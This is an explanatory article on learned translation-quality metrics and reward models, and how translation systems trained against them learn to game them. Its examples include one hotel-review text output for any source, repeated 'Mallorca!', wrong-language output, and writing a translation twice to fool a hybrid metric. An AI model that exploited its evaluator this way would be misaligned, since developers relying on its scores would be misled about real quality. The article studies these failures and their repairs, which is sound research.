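# Why learned evaluation metrics can be gamed: biased training data and the way metrics are built

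## What a learned metric is and how it is trained

A learned metric is a neural model that scores the output of another model. Most research on such metrics concerns machine translation, where developers constantly need scores to compare two versions of a system, pick the best of several candidate translations, or provide a target for a system in training. Human judges are too slow and expensive for most of this work, so developers use learned metrics instead. They train the metric on ratings that people gave to earlier translations, or build it on a language model already trained on a large body of text. Often they do both.

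A good metric's scores agree fairly well with human opinion on ordinary translations. But some texts get high scores even though no reader would accept them as translations, and a system trained to score well on the metric can find them. This problem extends beyond translation. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that evaluation metrics do the same job as reward models, whose scores steer the training of chatbots. Both take generated content and return a numerical score for its quality.

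### The scoring task

A translation metric uses up to three texts. The source is the passage in the original language, the hypothesis is the candidate translation, and the reference is a human translation of the source. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the source is the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), the hypothesis is "I don't speak Spanish!", and the score is 25 per cent. A reference-free metric, also known as a quality estimation system, uses only the source and the hypothesis. Those are usually the only texts available once a translation system is in service, because nobody has translated the source yet.

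The older scores count overlap between hypothesis and reference. BLEU, which dates from 2002, takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the hypothesis and computes the share that also occurs in the reference. With p₁ to p₄ for those shares,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where BP is a penalty for hypotheses shorter than the reference. chrF uses sequences of up to six characters in place of words. It combines precision P, the share of the hypothesis's sequences that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the hypothesis:

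chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Neither formula contains anything learned, and the Italian example shows why that is a problem. The wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words with the reference "We don't speak Italian", while the correct translation "None of us speaks Italian" shares only one of its five. chrF gives some credit for "speaks" because it contains "speak", but it cannot reward a synonym with different letters. BLEU also weights every word equally, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, so it cannot tell a serious error from a minor one.

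The field moved to learned metrics because their scores agreed better with people's. Researchers test metrics mainly at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions. Teams submit translations, people rate a sample of them, and a companion competition ranks metrics by how well they agree with those ratings, both on single segments (a sentence or a short passage) and on whole systems. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sums up the results of the early 2020s, when trained metrics correlated much better with human judgement than string matching did.

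### Metric paradigms

A metric paradigm is the way a metric turns texts into a score. Yan and colleagues sort metrics into the matching, regression and generation paradigms. Prompting a language model to judge texts has since become a fourth.

**Matching.** BLEU and chrF match strings. BERTScore matches embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a pre-trained language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Two tokens with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them is then close to 1. BERTScore compares each hypothesis token hᵢ with every reference token rⱼ, keeps the best match and averages. Then it does the same from the reference's side:

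P = average over i of the largest cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)

R = average over j of the largest cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore's soft matching treats "speaks" and "speak" as similar. The drawback is that it also treats "Spanish" and "Italian" as similar, because a language model places them near each other. BERTScore needs no human ratings, since everything it has learned comes from the pre-trained model.

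**Regression.** Here the makers take a pre-trained model, add an output layer that produces one number, and train the whole on translations that people have rated. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average squared error small:

loss = average of (score − human rating)²

BLEURT is the simpler of the two best-known examples. It feeds the hypothesis and the reference into the language model BERT as one sequence, so BERT can relate words in one text to words in the other. BERT returns a vector v for the pair, and the output layer computes score = w·v + b, where w and b are learned.

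COMET keeps the texts apart for longer. Its encoder, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, reads the source, the hypothesis and the reference in separate passes and produces an embedding for every token. A pooling step then condenses each text into one vector, giving s, h and r. COMET sets these side by side with their products and differences, taken number by number, and passes the result to a small neural network f:

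score = f(h, r, h×s, h×r, |h − s|, |h − r|)

COMET converts the hypothesis and the reference into separate vectors that represent their meanings before comparing them, and no step checks whether a particular name or number is preserved. COMETKiwi, the reference-free relative of COMET, is built more like BLEURT and encodes the hypothesis together with the source.

The training approach stays the same when the underlying model is newer. Google's MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, but it still learns to reproduce human scores, and Lavie and colleagues describe it as a regression model.

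**Generation.** BARTScore asks how probable one text is, given another. It uses BART, a model that generates text token by token and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an input text a and an output text b of m tokens,

BARTScore(a → b) = (1/m) × Σ log p(bₜ | a, b₁ … bₜ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the scores are negative and better ones are closer to zero. If BART gives each token a probability of one half, the score is about −0.69; at one tenth it is about −2.30. Scoring the hypothesis given the source measures faithfulness, scoring the hypothesis given the reference measures a kind of precision, and scoring the reference given the hypothesis measures a kind of recall. Yan and colleagues combined precision and recall for translation into English and used the faithfulness score for other languages.

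Like BERTScore, this approach uses no human ratings. It assumes that good translations are the ones a language model assigns high probability to. The approach was still in use in 2025, when UvA-MT, an entry in WMT's competition, scored translations by their average token likelihood under a version of Gemma 3. The same team had also entered that model as a translator, so the model scored its own output.

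**Prompted judgement.** The last paradigm replaces the formula with an instruction to a general-purpose language model. A program sends the model a prompt containing the source, the hypothesis and sometimes a reference, then reads the score out of the reply. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, use about the simplest version possible. They prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate each segment without listing errors or justifying the score, and they send up to 20 segments at a time to save money. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, built a more elaborate judge, TransRubric, which checks the translation against a rubric, labels each problem with a type and a severity, and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

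Such a model needs no training on translation ratings, but the ratings can still influence the metric through the choice of prompt. Garland and Berger tested many prompts on human-rated translations from earlier competitions and kept those that best separated good translations from bad.

### Where the training data come from

Public ratings of translations come from annotation campaigns such as WMT's, and the rating method has changed several times. The periods below follow the data that WMT (2026) lists for metric developers, with later methods added.

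| Rating method | What the annotator does | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Relative ranking | Puts competing translations in order | 2008–15 |
| Direct assessment (DA) | Gives one number from 0 to 100 | 2016–22 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error with its category and severity; a formula computes the score | 2020–24, and two language pairs in 2025 |
| Error span annotation (ESA) | Marks errors and their severity, then gives a number from 0 to 100 | 2025 |
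| Contrastive ESA | Does the same with three translations in view | 2026 |

In MQM, a minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. MQM takes longer and costs more than DA, but it ties the score to specific errors, whereas a DA annotator can only report an overall impression. DA is still the most plentiful training material, according to Zouhar and colleagues.

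COMET-22, which became a standard baseline, was trained on DA ratings of translations from the 2017 to 2019 competitions and on a separate corpus of rated translations. MetricX-25 was trained in two stages, first on DA scores put on a common scale, then on a mixture of DA and MQM scores with each example labeled by score type. For both metrics, the rated texts are mostly real output from competing translation systems, and the ratings are skewed, with typical levels that differ between language pairs.

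Human ratings are scarce, so some builders add synthetic examples. BLEURT was trained on a large number of artificial sentence pairs as well as rated data. RoBERTa-LS, a 2025 variant of COMET, was designed for longer passages, but the available ratings were for short ones. Its training passages were made by joining neighbouring segments. Each passage was given the average of its segments' ratings, weighted by length, without any annotator reading it as a whole.

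These metrics are built on a pre-trained model, whose training corpus is far larger than any set of ratings. From that corpus, the model learns that "speaks" and "speak" are forms of the same word, or that an Italian sentence and an English one mean the same thing. It may also pick up tendencies, such as assigning higher probability to phrases that were common in the corpus. BERTScore and BARTScore have no training beyond this stage.

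### Metrics in use in 2026

Prompted language models now agree most closely with human ratings. In the official results for the 2026 competition, which the Tencent team reproduces, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash reached an average agreement of 0.830 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.828, both without reference translations. These figures average a segment-level and a system-level measure over eight language directions, and perfect agreement would be 1. TransRubric, running on the same Gemini model, reached 0.832 in its developers' own test. Tencent also uses prompted judges to develop its translation systems, mainly TransRubric, with an older design, GEMBA, as a check.

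The regression metrics are still used. WMT listed COMET-22 among its planned baselines for 2026, and Garland and Berger used COMETKiwi and xCOMET, a larger model that also marks errors, as baselines for their prompts.

The claim that learned metrics agree better with people depends on the metric and the test set, though, and it holds less firmly now than it did in 2022. In the same 2026 results, chrF scored 0.746, slightly ahead of COMET-22 at 0.736 and well ahead of COMETKiwi at 0.575. A year earlier, Lavie and colleagues found chrF and two embedding-matching metrics at the top of the segment-level ranking wherever references were available. COMET-22 was trained on single sentences, and the competition has used longer passages since 2025, which may explain part of the decline.

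WMT (2026) announced that its references would be machine output corrected by people, or would be generated and selected automatically, instead of being translated from scratch. A metric that uses these references therefore depends partly on machine output.

### Noise, bias and exploitable weaknesses

A metric can be wrong in several ways, and they have different consequences. It helps to write the error for a hypothesis h as

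error(h) = score(h) − real quality(h)

with both on the same scale.

In a noisy metric, the errors scatter around zero without any pattern. Some of this noise comes from the ratings. When the Tencent team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100, the ten scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also reports low agreement among annotators, even under the more careful MQM and ESA methods. Prompted metrics add more noise because the same prompt can produce different scores on different runs. For TransRubric, the standard deviation over ten runs was 3.31 points. Such noise matters much less for judging a system than for judging one sentence. If the errors are independent, averaging over 400 segments cuts the noise to a twentieth.

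A biased metric errs in a consistent direction for some kind of text, so averaging does not remove the error. For example, *XQ-MEval* (2026) ran nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that the scores depended on the language as well as on the quality. Such a bias distorts a comparison between a Finnish system and a German one. It may do no harm in a comparison among Finnish systems, because if every Finnish translation gets five undeserved points, the systems' ranking stays the same.

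An exploitable weakness is a class of outputs that the metric scores well above their real quality and that a system or a person can find. Such outputs might be so rare among ordinary translations that no correlation with human ratings would reveal them, and the metric would look excellent until somebody searched for them. A bias becomes exploitable when it favours something the translating system controls, such as the phrasing or length of its output or whether it repeats itself. A bias towards a particular target language is not exploitable in this way, because the system does not choose the language.

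"Bias" here can also describe the training data. A distribution bias is a pattern in that data that the metric learns even though it doesn't reflect translation quality. Very frequent texts, skewed ratings, or the absence of certain kinds of bad translation can create such a pattern.

Yan and colleagues attribute exploitable weaknesses in learned metrics mainly to distribution bias in the training data and to the metric paradigm, which can tend to give certain texts high scores whether or not they are good translations.

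## Training a translation system against the metric

Yan and colleagues looked for weaknesses in metrics by training translation systems to score as high as possible on one metric at a time. Any weakness that the training exploits appears in the system's output, so the researchers don't have to guess what the bad translations will look like.

### Minimum risk training

Training normally raises the probability that a translation system assigns to each token of a human reference translation, without using a metric. Minimum risk training (MRT) adds a second stage that uses one. The system produces several candidate translations of a sentence, the metric scores them, and training shifts probability towards the candidates with better scores. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) adapted MRT from older statistical systems to neural ones.

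The "risk" is the loss to expect from the system's own output:

R(θ) = Σ P(y | x; θ) × Δ(y, r)

The sum runs over all training pairs of a source x and a reference r, and over all possible translations y. P is the probability that a system with parameters θ produces y, and Δ is the loss for y. When the system is trained against a metric, Δ is the negative of the metric's score, so minimizing the risk maximizes the average score.

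Nobody can add up all possible translations of a sentence. Training therefore uses a small set of candidates and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If candidate i has the rescaled probability qᵢ and the score sᵢ, and s̄ is the average score weighted by these probabilities, training moves the parameters in the direction

Σ qᵢ × (sᵢ − s̄) × gradient of log P(yᵢ | x)

This formula uses only the metric's score, so the metric can be BLEU or a neural network, and training needs no access to its inner workings. Training raises the probability of candidates that score above the average of the set and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

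Suppose a system has three candidate translations for a sentence. A is sound, B is poor but overrated by the metric, and C is mediocre. Their average score, weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.777. For simplicity, assume that training changes each candidate's probability by 10 × its probability × (its score − the average score), where 10 is the step size.

| Candidate | Probability | Score | Distance from average | Probability after one step |
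|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.023 | 0.738 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.87 | +0.093 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.077 | 0.069 |

A gains the most probability in absolute terms, but B grows fastest relative to its size, nearly doubling while A grows by 23 per cent. The average score is now 0.807, above A's 0.80, so from the next step on A, the sound translation, loses probability and only B gains.

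In real training, the candidates' probabilities do not change independently, because they all depend on the same parameters. The factor qᵢ in the formula also gives a very improbable candidate little influence at first, and a text that never appears among the candidates has no influence. For an overrated text to dominate, the metric must score it highly and the translation system must also be fairly likely to produce it.

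### The experiment

Yan and colleagues tested BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, a regression metric from 2022. They ran UniTE in two ways, comparing the hypothesis with the reference alone and with both the reference and the source, which gave seven scores in total. They translated between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. Training on each score in each of the six directions took 42 MRT runs.

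For each translation direction, they first trained a standard translation network on human translations, using 1.3 million sentence pairs for Chinese, 2.5 million for Finnish and 4.3 million for German. MRT then used 12 candidates per sentence from beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only the most probable partial ones. From each run, they took the version that scored highest on the optimised metric and recorded how much its scores on the other metrics had changed since the start of MRT.

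Yan and colleagues identify failures by looking for cases where the optimised metric rises while the others fall steeply, and by inspecting the resulting translations. They have no human ratings of those translations, and they acknowledge that their approach would miss a weakness that all the metrics share.

### The collapse

Most runs changed the scores little. Optimising BLEU barely raised it, because the researchers had already used it to select the starting systems. Optimising BERTScore also had little effect. But when they optimised an English-to-German system for BLEURT, BLEURT rose by 14.96 per cent while BLEU fell by 100 per cent, to zero, and COMET fell by 435 per cent, from a positive score to well below zero.

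For a large part of the test set, the system produced the same German text about a pleasant hotel, regardless of the source. The text praises the location and the staff twice and contains a nonexistent word, "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". It scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when the reference was "a", and 0.83 when the reference was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. The most common form of the hotel text appeared 689 times among the outputs for 3,003 test sentences, and another form, which differs by one capital letter, appeared 386 times. Together they account for 36 per cent of the output.

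They also measured the repetition as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the output that consists of sentence i. If all 3,003 outputs are different, H is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55. The human references have an entropy of 11.55, so apart from a handful at most, none of them repeats another. The system trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58, as if it had used about 96 sentences equally often. Even that understates the problem. Entropy counts only exact repeats, so the two hotel texts count as different sentences.

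BARTScore failed in another way. After the German-to-English run, the two most frequent outputs, which appeared 141 and 137 times, were both "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, at different lengths. The table gives the changes in both metrics for all six translation directions. A 92 per cent rise in BARTScore means that the score covered 92 per cent of the distance to its maximum of zero.

| Direction | BLEURT, when optimised | BLEU in that run | MRT steps to best BLEURT | BARTScore, when optimised | BLEU in that run |
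|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +14.96% | −100% | 5,750 | +92.15% | −100% |
| English to Chinese | +28.97% | −96.77% | 3,500 | +88.89% | −100% |
| English to Finnish | +2.19% | −51.22% | 1,400 | +83.08% | −100% |
| German to English | +0.36% | −1.27% | 100 | +39.02% | −99.68% |
| Chinese to English | +1.65% | −7.05% | 550 | +37.25% | −98.02% |
| Finnish to English | +0.29% | −3.67% | 250 | +1.20% | −7.87% |

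BLEURT collapsed only in translation out of English, and in Finnish only about halfway. BARTScore collapsed everywhere except from Finnish to English.

COMET did not collapse in any translation direction. Zouhar and colleagues credit this study with finding universal translations for COMET, but it found them only for BLEURT and BARTScore. (Other researchers have since found hub texts for COMET by searching for them directly.) Optimising for COMET from English to German raised its score by 13 per cent and the scores of both versions of UniTE by about 10 per cent, but BLEU fell by 15 per cent. The results for UniTE are less clear. When the researchers optimised for the version that also uses the source text, BLEU fell by 39 per cent and COMET by 4 per cent. They suggest that the system was choosing different words with much the same meaning as the reference. That may be right, but human readers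 would need to confirm it.

### Frequent texts as an explanation for BLEURT

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to frequent sentences in the training data. The translation system's corpus contains many similar sentences, which makes them easy to produce even when the source is unrelated. BLEURT scores them highly because, they suggest, its own training data come from the same corpus and have the same bias.

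The researchers have direct but limited evidence for the translation system. They found a large number of hotel reviews in the German–English corpus, and every example they print contains the phrase "the room was clean and comfortable". They do not count the reviews, and they did not train a second system without them. Still, the reviews plausibly explain why a hotel sentence would appear among the 12 candidates for an unrelated source, which has to happen before MRT can reinforce it.

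However, frequent reviews cannot be the whole explanation. The German-to-English system was trained on the same 4.3 million sentence pairs, including the same reviews on the English side, but BLEURT did not lead it to a universal translation. The English-to-Chinese system was trained on a different corpus and collapsed nearly as badly as the English-to-German one. That corpus may also contain frequent texts, but the study shows repeated outputs only for the two German directions.

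The claim about the metric's data is an inference, and the published account of BLEURT fits it poorly. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) describes two kinds of material used to train the pre-trained model BERT further. One was 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words, deleting words, or translating a passage into another language and back. The other was human ratings of news translations from WMT's 2017 to 2019 competitions. Neither source is the corpus with the hotel reviews. *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task* (2022), which describes a later metric in the same style, also traces BLEURT's artificial pairs to Wikipedia. It explains that RoBLEURT used translation corpora instead because material from outside translation might do harm.

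Sellam and colleagues describe the original English metric, but Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20, a later multilingual version whose training data may differ. Still, the original recipe suggests another kind of distribution bias that would explain the result at least as well. Each artificial pair joins a sentence to an altered copy of itself. Training data made up of such pairs and real translations rarely includes a fluent text next to an unrelated reference, so the metric has little chance to learn that such a text deserves a very low score. If this explanation is right, the problem comes from missing cases, and hotel reviews need not be frequent in the metric's data.

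Retraining BLEURT without hotel reviews, or with added mismatched pairs that have low ratings, and then repeating the run would distinguish between these explanations. Yan and colleagues did not retrain any metric, so the link between the hotel text and BLEURT's data remains a hypothesis.

It is also unclear why the collapse depended on the direction of translation. BLEURT may have no universal translation in English because it was trained on more English text. Alternatively, one may exist, but the runs into English may not have optimised against the metric hard enough to find it. In those runs, the BLEURT score rose by less than 2 per cent and peaked after 100 to 550 steps, compared with 1,400 to 5,750 steps in the runs out of English.

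An earlier experiment suggests that English is a safer target language. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained systems on an older version of BLEURT to translate into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. Their method took ten candidate translations per sentence and widened the gap in probability between the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones. BLEURT scores rose for all four languages and none of the systems collapsed, although BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese.

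Shu and colleagues had annotators compare outputs from the BLEURT-trained system with those from the system it started from, across German, Russian and Japanese. For coverage of the content, annotators preferred the BLEURT-trained system in 23 per cent of cases and the original in 17 per cent; the rest were ties. For adequacy, the figures were almost equal, at 24 and 22 per cent. The researchers also read 40 translations that received very different BLEURT and BLEU scores, and considered 25 of them better than before and 5 worse. So a large fall in BLEU does not by itself prove that a system has learned to exploit a metric. However, the BLEURT gains were small (from 0.086 to 0.155 for Russian, on a scale where translations typically differ by about 0.48), and harder training might have produced a different result.

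### The generation paradigm as an explanation for BARTScore

For BARTScore, Yan and colleagues blame the way the metric is built. It scores a text by the probability of generating it, which favours texts that are easy to generate, and repeated words are among the easiest. Translation systems also produce repeated words early in training, before they have learned much about the source.

As an invented example, suppose the first "Mallorca!" is unexpected and has a log-probability of −8. Repetition makes the word almost certain to appear again, so suppose each of the next 40 copies has a log-probability of −0.05. The average is then (−8 − 40 × 0.05) / 41, or −0.24. A good translation with a log-probability of −0.7 per token would score much worse. Any metric that averages log-probabilities over the hypothesis rewards repetition in this way, whatever data its model was trained on.

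For translation into English, BARTScore also included recall, the probability of the reference given the hypothesis. The researchers also ran MRT with recall alone and found "universal suffixes", endings that the system could attach to a correct translation without lowering its score. With recall alone, BART never computes a probability for the hypothesis, so the suffix's ease of generation cannot explain why the score didn't fall. More likely, BART ignored the extra words when it predicted the reference. This may be partly because the version of BART used for English was trained to summarise news articles, a task in which much of the input can be ignored.

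Ease of generation explains why the system repeats a word, but not why that word is "Mallorca", the name of a holiday island. "Mallorca" looks like travel text, and the German–English corpus is full of hotel reviews. The paradigm may therefore favour repetition while the translation system's data supplies the word. The paradigm was not enough to cause a collapse from Finnish to English, where BARTScore rose by only 1.20 per cent.

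The regression paradigm cannot explain BLEURT's collapse either, because COMET and UniTE are also regression metrics and did not collapse. They differ from BLEURT in pre-trained model, training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot identify which of the three made them more robust.

### The repairs

Yan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the collapse, both on the English-to-German run with BLEURT. One was to bring back ordinary training. They mixed the MRT loss with the token-level loss that rewards the system for predicting the reference:

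L = λ × L(MRT) + (1 − λ) × L(token)

With pure MRT (λ = 1), the system collapsed. The best results came at λ = 0.6 and 0.4, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed steady and the trained metrics rose. Stopping pure MRT before the collapse gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall.

The other fix was to optimise two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET worked, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent. With either combination, the entropy of the output returned to 11.55, the same as for human translations. This shows only that the sentences differed from one another, but the other metrics had also recovered.

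The researchers took these results as support for adding word-level information to sentence-level metrics. The mixed loss fits that idea, and so does the combination with BERTScore, which matches individual tokens. But the combination with COMET also prevented the collapse, even though COMET compares whole texts. A simpler explanation is that the two combined metrics have different weaknesses. A text has to score well on both, and the hotel text scores very low on COMET.

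The repairs do little to explain why BLEURT overrates the hotel text. The mixed loss pulls the translation system back towards human translations whether BLEURT's flaw comes from skewed data, missing cases or the architecture. BLEURT is unchanged, so it still gives the hotel text a high score.

### Later runs against newer metrics

The metrics in this experiment date from 2022 or earlier, and training methods have also changed since then. Developers now mostly start from large language models and use reinforcement learning, which, like MRT, samples several outputs, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many later runs use reference-free metrics, which allow training on text that nobody has translated.

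*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training two translation models against reference-free versions of COMET and UniTE. For each source text, the model generated eight candidate translations and was then trained on the highest-scoring one as if it were a human translation. With the main metric, the reward kept rising while quality, measured by BLEURT, fell in three of four settings. This happened because the metric scored some bad translations above correct ones. In one example from Chinese, a correct translation of a heading about the rule for drinking a brand of whisky scored 2.84. A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58, and the correct heading followed by an invented list of advice on responsible drinking scored 5.60. Such errors were rare at first, but whenever one scored highest among the candidates, it became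 training data for the next round.

The worst results came from a smaller model that translated between Ukrainian, Czech and English. Its average BLEURT score fell by 18.0 points, mostly because it wrote in the wrong language. Yet the reference-based COMET-22, which was used only to check the results, rose by 2.4 points. A metric that did not collapse in one experiment may therefore fail to detect a collapse in another, and comparing metrics works as a test only when they do not share the weakness. After He et al. excluded candidates that were in the wrong language or had an implausible length, BLEURT ended 6.6 points above its starting value.

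Not every run ends badly. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) reports training an English-to-German system with rewards from xCOMET, which uses the reference translation. With rewards for individual tokens, BLEU fell from 43.07 to 42.63, while COMET-22 rose from 87.18 to 88.27 and a recent version of COMETKiwi rose from 72.57 to 75.16. English and German are well-resourced languages and the system was already good, which probably helped. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) includes a reward that adds BLEU to COMETKiwi, much like the combined metrics of 2023.

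The most recent of these experiments used a much stronger metric and produced one of the most complete collapses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters against MetricX-24, Google's entry in the 2024 competition, without references. They concentrated on language directions in which the model was weak. The share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 per cent. For translation out of seven major test languages, a multilingual version of BLEU fell from 15.73 to 1.47. They also found that the metric gave a perfect score to an output that merely copied the source.

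In these failures, the system has found a procedure that works for every source, such as translating into whichever language is convenient, rather than a single sentence like the hotel text. Frequent texts in the training data are an unlikely cause. MetricX received the source and the hypothesis but not the target language, so it had no basis for penalizing a good Korean translation of an English sentence when the task called for Chinese. More or better-balanced ratings could not fully solve this, because the metric would still lack that information.

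Liu and colleagues also describe an exploit that they attribute to the metric's hybrid design. MetricX-24 accepts either a source and a hypothesis or a source, a hypothesis and a reference, joined into one text. In a preliminary run, a small model with half a billion parameters learned to write its translation twice. The metric apparently treated the second copy as a matching reference and gave a high score. The small model did this in every case, while larger models never did. The researchers did not test a version of the metric without the hybrid design, but their explanation is more specific than the one for BARTScore, since the exploit depends on a particular feature of the input format.

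The repair again adds simple checks to the learned score. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible reward. Otherwise, the reward is the MetricX score plus a bonus for word alignment, which measures how many words in the source and the translation have a counterpart in the other text. The language check alone reduced wrong-language output to 3.96 per cent, but the multilingual BLEU score reached only 12.38, below its starting value, because the model now added material that was not in the source. Adding word alignment raised BLEU to 18.11. xCOMET scores were higher without word alignment, at 70.84 against 70.25, so a developer relying on xCOMET would have chosen the system with the lower BLEU score. Human annotators compared the fully repaired system with the original model for two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the repaired system in 42 per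 cent of cases and the original in 24 per cent. From English to Kannada, they preferred the repaired system in 51 per cent and the original in 10 per cent.

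## Searching for bad texts that score well

Researchers can also look for a metric's weaknesses without training a translation system against it, by searching for texts that the metric scores highly. Searching an existing system's outputs finds errors that a developer may well encounter in practice. Researchers can find more extreme failures by searching all possible texts, but a translation system might never produce them.

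### One sentence for a whole test set

The simplest search goes through a list of existing sentences. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) searched the training sentences of several captioning datasets and one dialogue dataset. For each dataset, they looked for the sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if a system gave it as the answer to every test item. On a set of short video clips, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 out of 100, compared with 47.9 for the best captioning system of the time. On the dialogue dataset, "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8, while two trained systems scored 4.5 and 6.2.

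They had picked these sentences for their BLEU scores, but the sentences often scored well on BERTScore too. For Chinese video captions, a sentence about a man in black dancing in a room got 0.531, and a trained captioning system got 0.597. The gap was much wider for photographs, where a sentence about a pizza on a table got 0.373 and a trained system got 0.628.

BLEU has no training data, so biased training data cannot explain its results. The likelier reason is that captions resemble one another. Many begin with "A man is", and the video set has up to 41 reference captions per clip, so a stock phrase has many chances to match. CIDEr, a captioning score that gives little weight to word sequences common to many captions, gave "A man is playing" only 0.15, against 0.78 for the best system. A single text can therefore score well across a dataset because its references are similar, and a different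 formula can remove most of the effect. Caglayan and colleagues report no scores of this kind for translation.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a method of choosing a translation that doubles as a search for a metric's weaknesses. The translation system samples many candidate translations of a source x. The metric scores each candidate h against every sample in turn, as if that sample were the reference, and the candidate with the best average wins:

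choice = the h in S with the largest (1/|S|) × Σ u(x, h, h′)

S is the set of samples, |S| is its size, the sum runs over every sample h′ in S, and u is the metric. As in MRT, "risk" means expected loss, but MBR decoding does not change the translation system. Developers use it to get better translations, and some entries in WMT's competitions have relied on it.

With a good metric, MBR decoding should reject errors that appear in only a few samples. Suppose 90 of 100 samples give a year as 1970 and ten give it as 1980. A candidate with 1980 differs from 90 of the samples it is scored against, so it can win only if the metric barely penalizes a wrong year.

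Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET often chose translations with errors. They trained two systems, one for each direction between German and English, sampled 100 translations of each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, and used COMET to choose among them. One chosen translation changed the year a musician left his band from 1970 to 1980, and another changed the name of Algeria's president from Tebboune to Tebboene. The researchers noticed several such cases in which most of the samples had the right number or name.

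To find out how common this was, the researchers used a program to find mismatches between the numbers in the source and those in the chosen translation. They then checked the mismatches by hand, since some, such as "3 pm" and "15:00", are not errors. When BLEU was used to choose the translation, 4.4 per cent of the numbers were wrong. The figure was 4.6 per cent with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, 7.2 per cent with a version of COMET trained on DA ratings, and 16.6 per cent with a version trained to predict MQM scores. MQM is the more careful rating method, so training on better ratings evidently does not guarantee that a metric is more sensitive to wrong numbers, though the experiment does not show why this version did so badly.

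The results for people's names were less uniform. From English to German, both versions of COMET kept far fewer names intact than the word-overlap selectors did. From German to English, the DA version did about as well as BLEU.

### The cost of a wrong digit

These errors might have come from the unusual setting. Sampled translations are often poor, and COMET's developers designed it to compare a translation with a human reference, not with another sample. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore measured how much a single error lowers a COMET score. They changed one thing in a human translation and recorded how far its average score against the same 100 samples fell. They used the DA version of COMET, which predicts standardised ratings, so a drop of 1 corresponds to about one standard deviation in the human ratings.

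| Change to the translation | Loss, German to English | Loss, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number replaced | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Whole name replaced | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| One letter of a noun replaced | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| Source text copied | 0.593 | 1.449 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.277 | 1.560 |

Misspelling a noun lowered the score 11 to 16 times as much as changing a digit, even though most readers would understand the misspelled word and a wrong digit can mislead them completely. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, only because of their wording. That is several times the drop from a wrong digit, so a candidate with the wrong number will often outscore one with the right number if the metric happens to slightly favor its wording.

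When human references replaced the samples, the penalties for changed numbers, names and nouns grew, but their proportions stayed much the same. COMET still penalized a changed letter in a noun 10 to 16 times as much as a changed digit. The weakness is therefore in COMET and not just in MBR decoding. BLEU and chrF++, by contrast, penalized changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns.

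Amrhein and Sennrich consider two explanations. Number errors may be too rare in COMET's training data, or XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, may have learned to represent different numbers in nearly the same way before COMET's developers trained it on ratings. When the researchers retrained COMET with artificial number errors, the weakness shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that rarity is not the only cause. They tested only COMET and only German and English, so they cannot separate the effect of COMET's architecture from that of its language model.

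### Human raters and fluent errors

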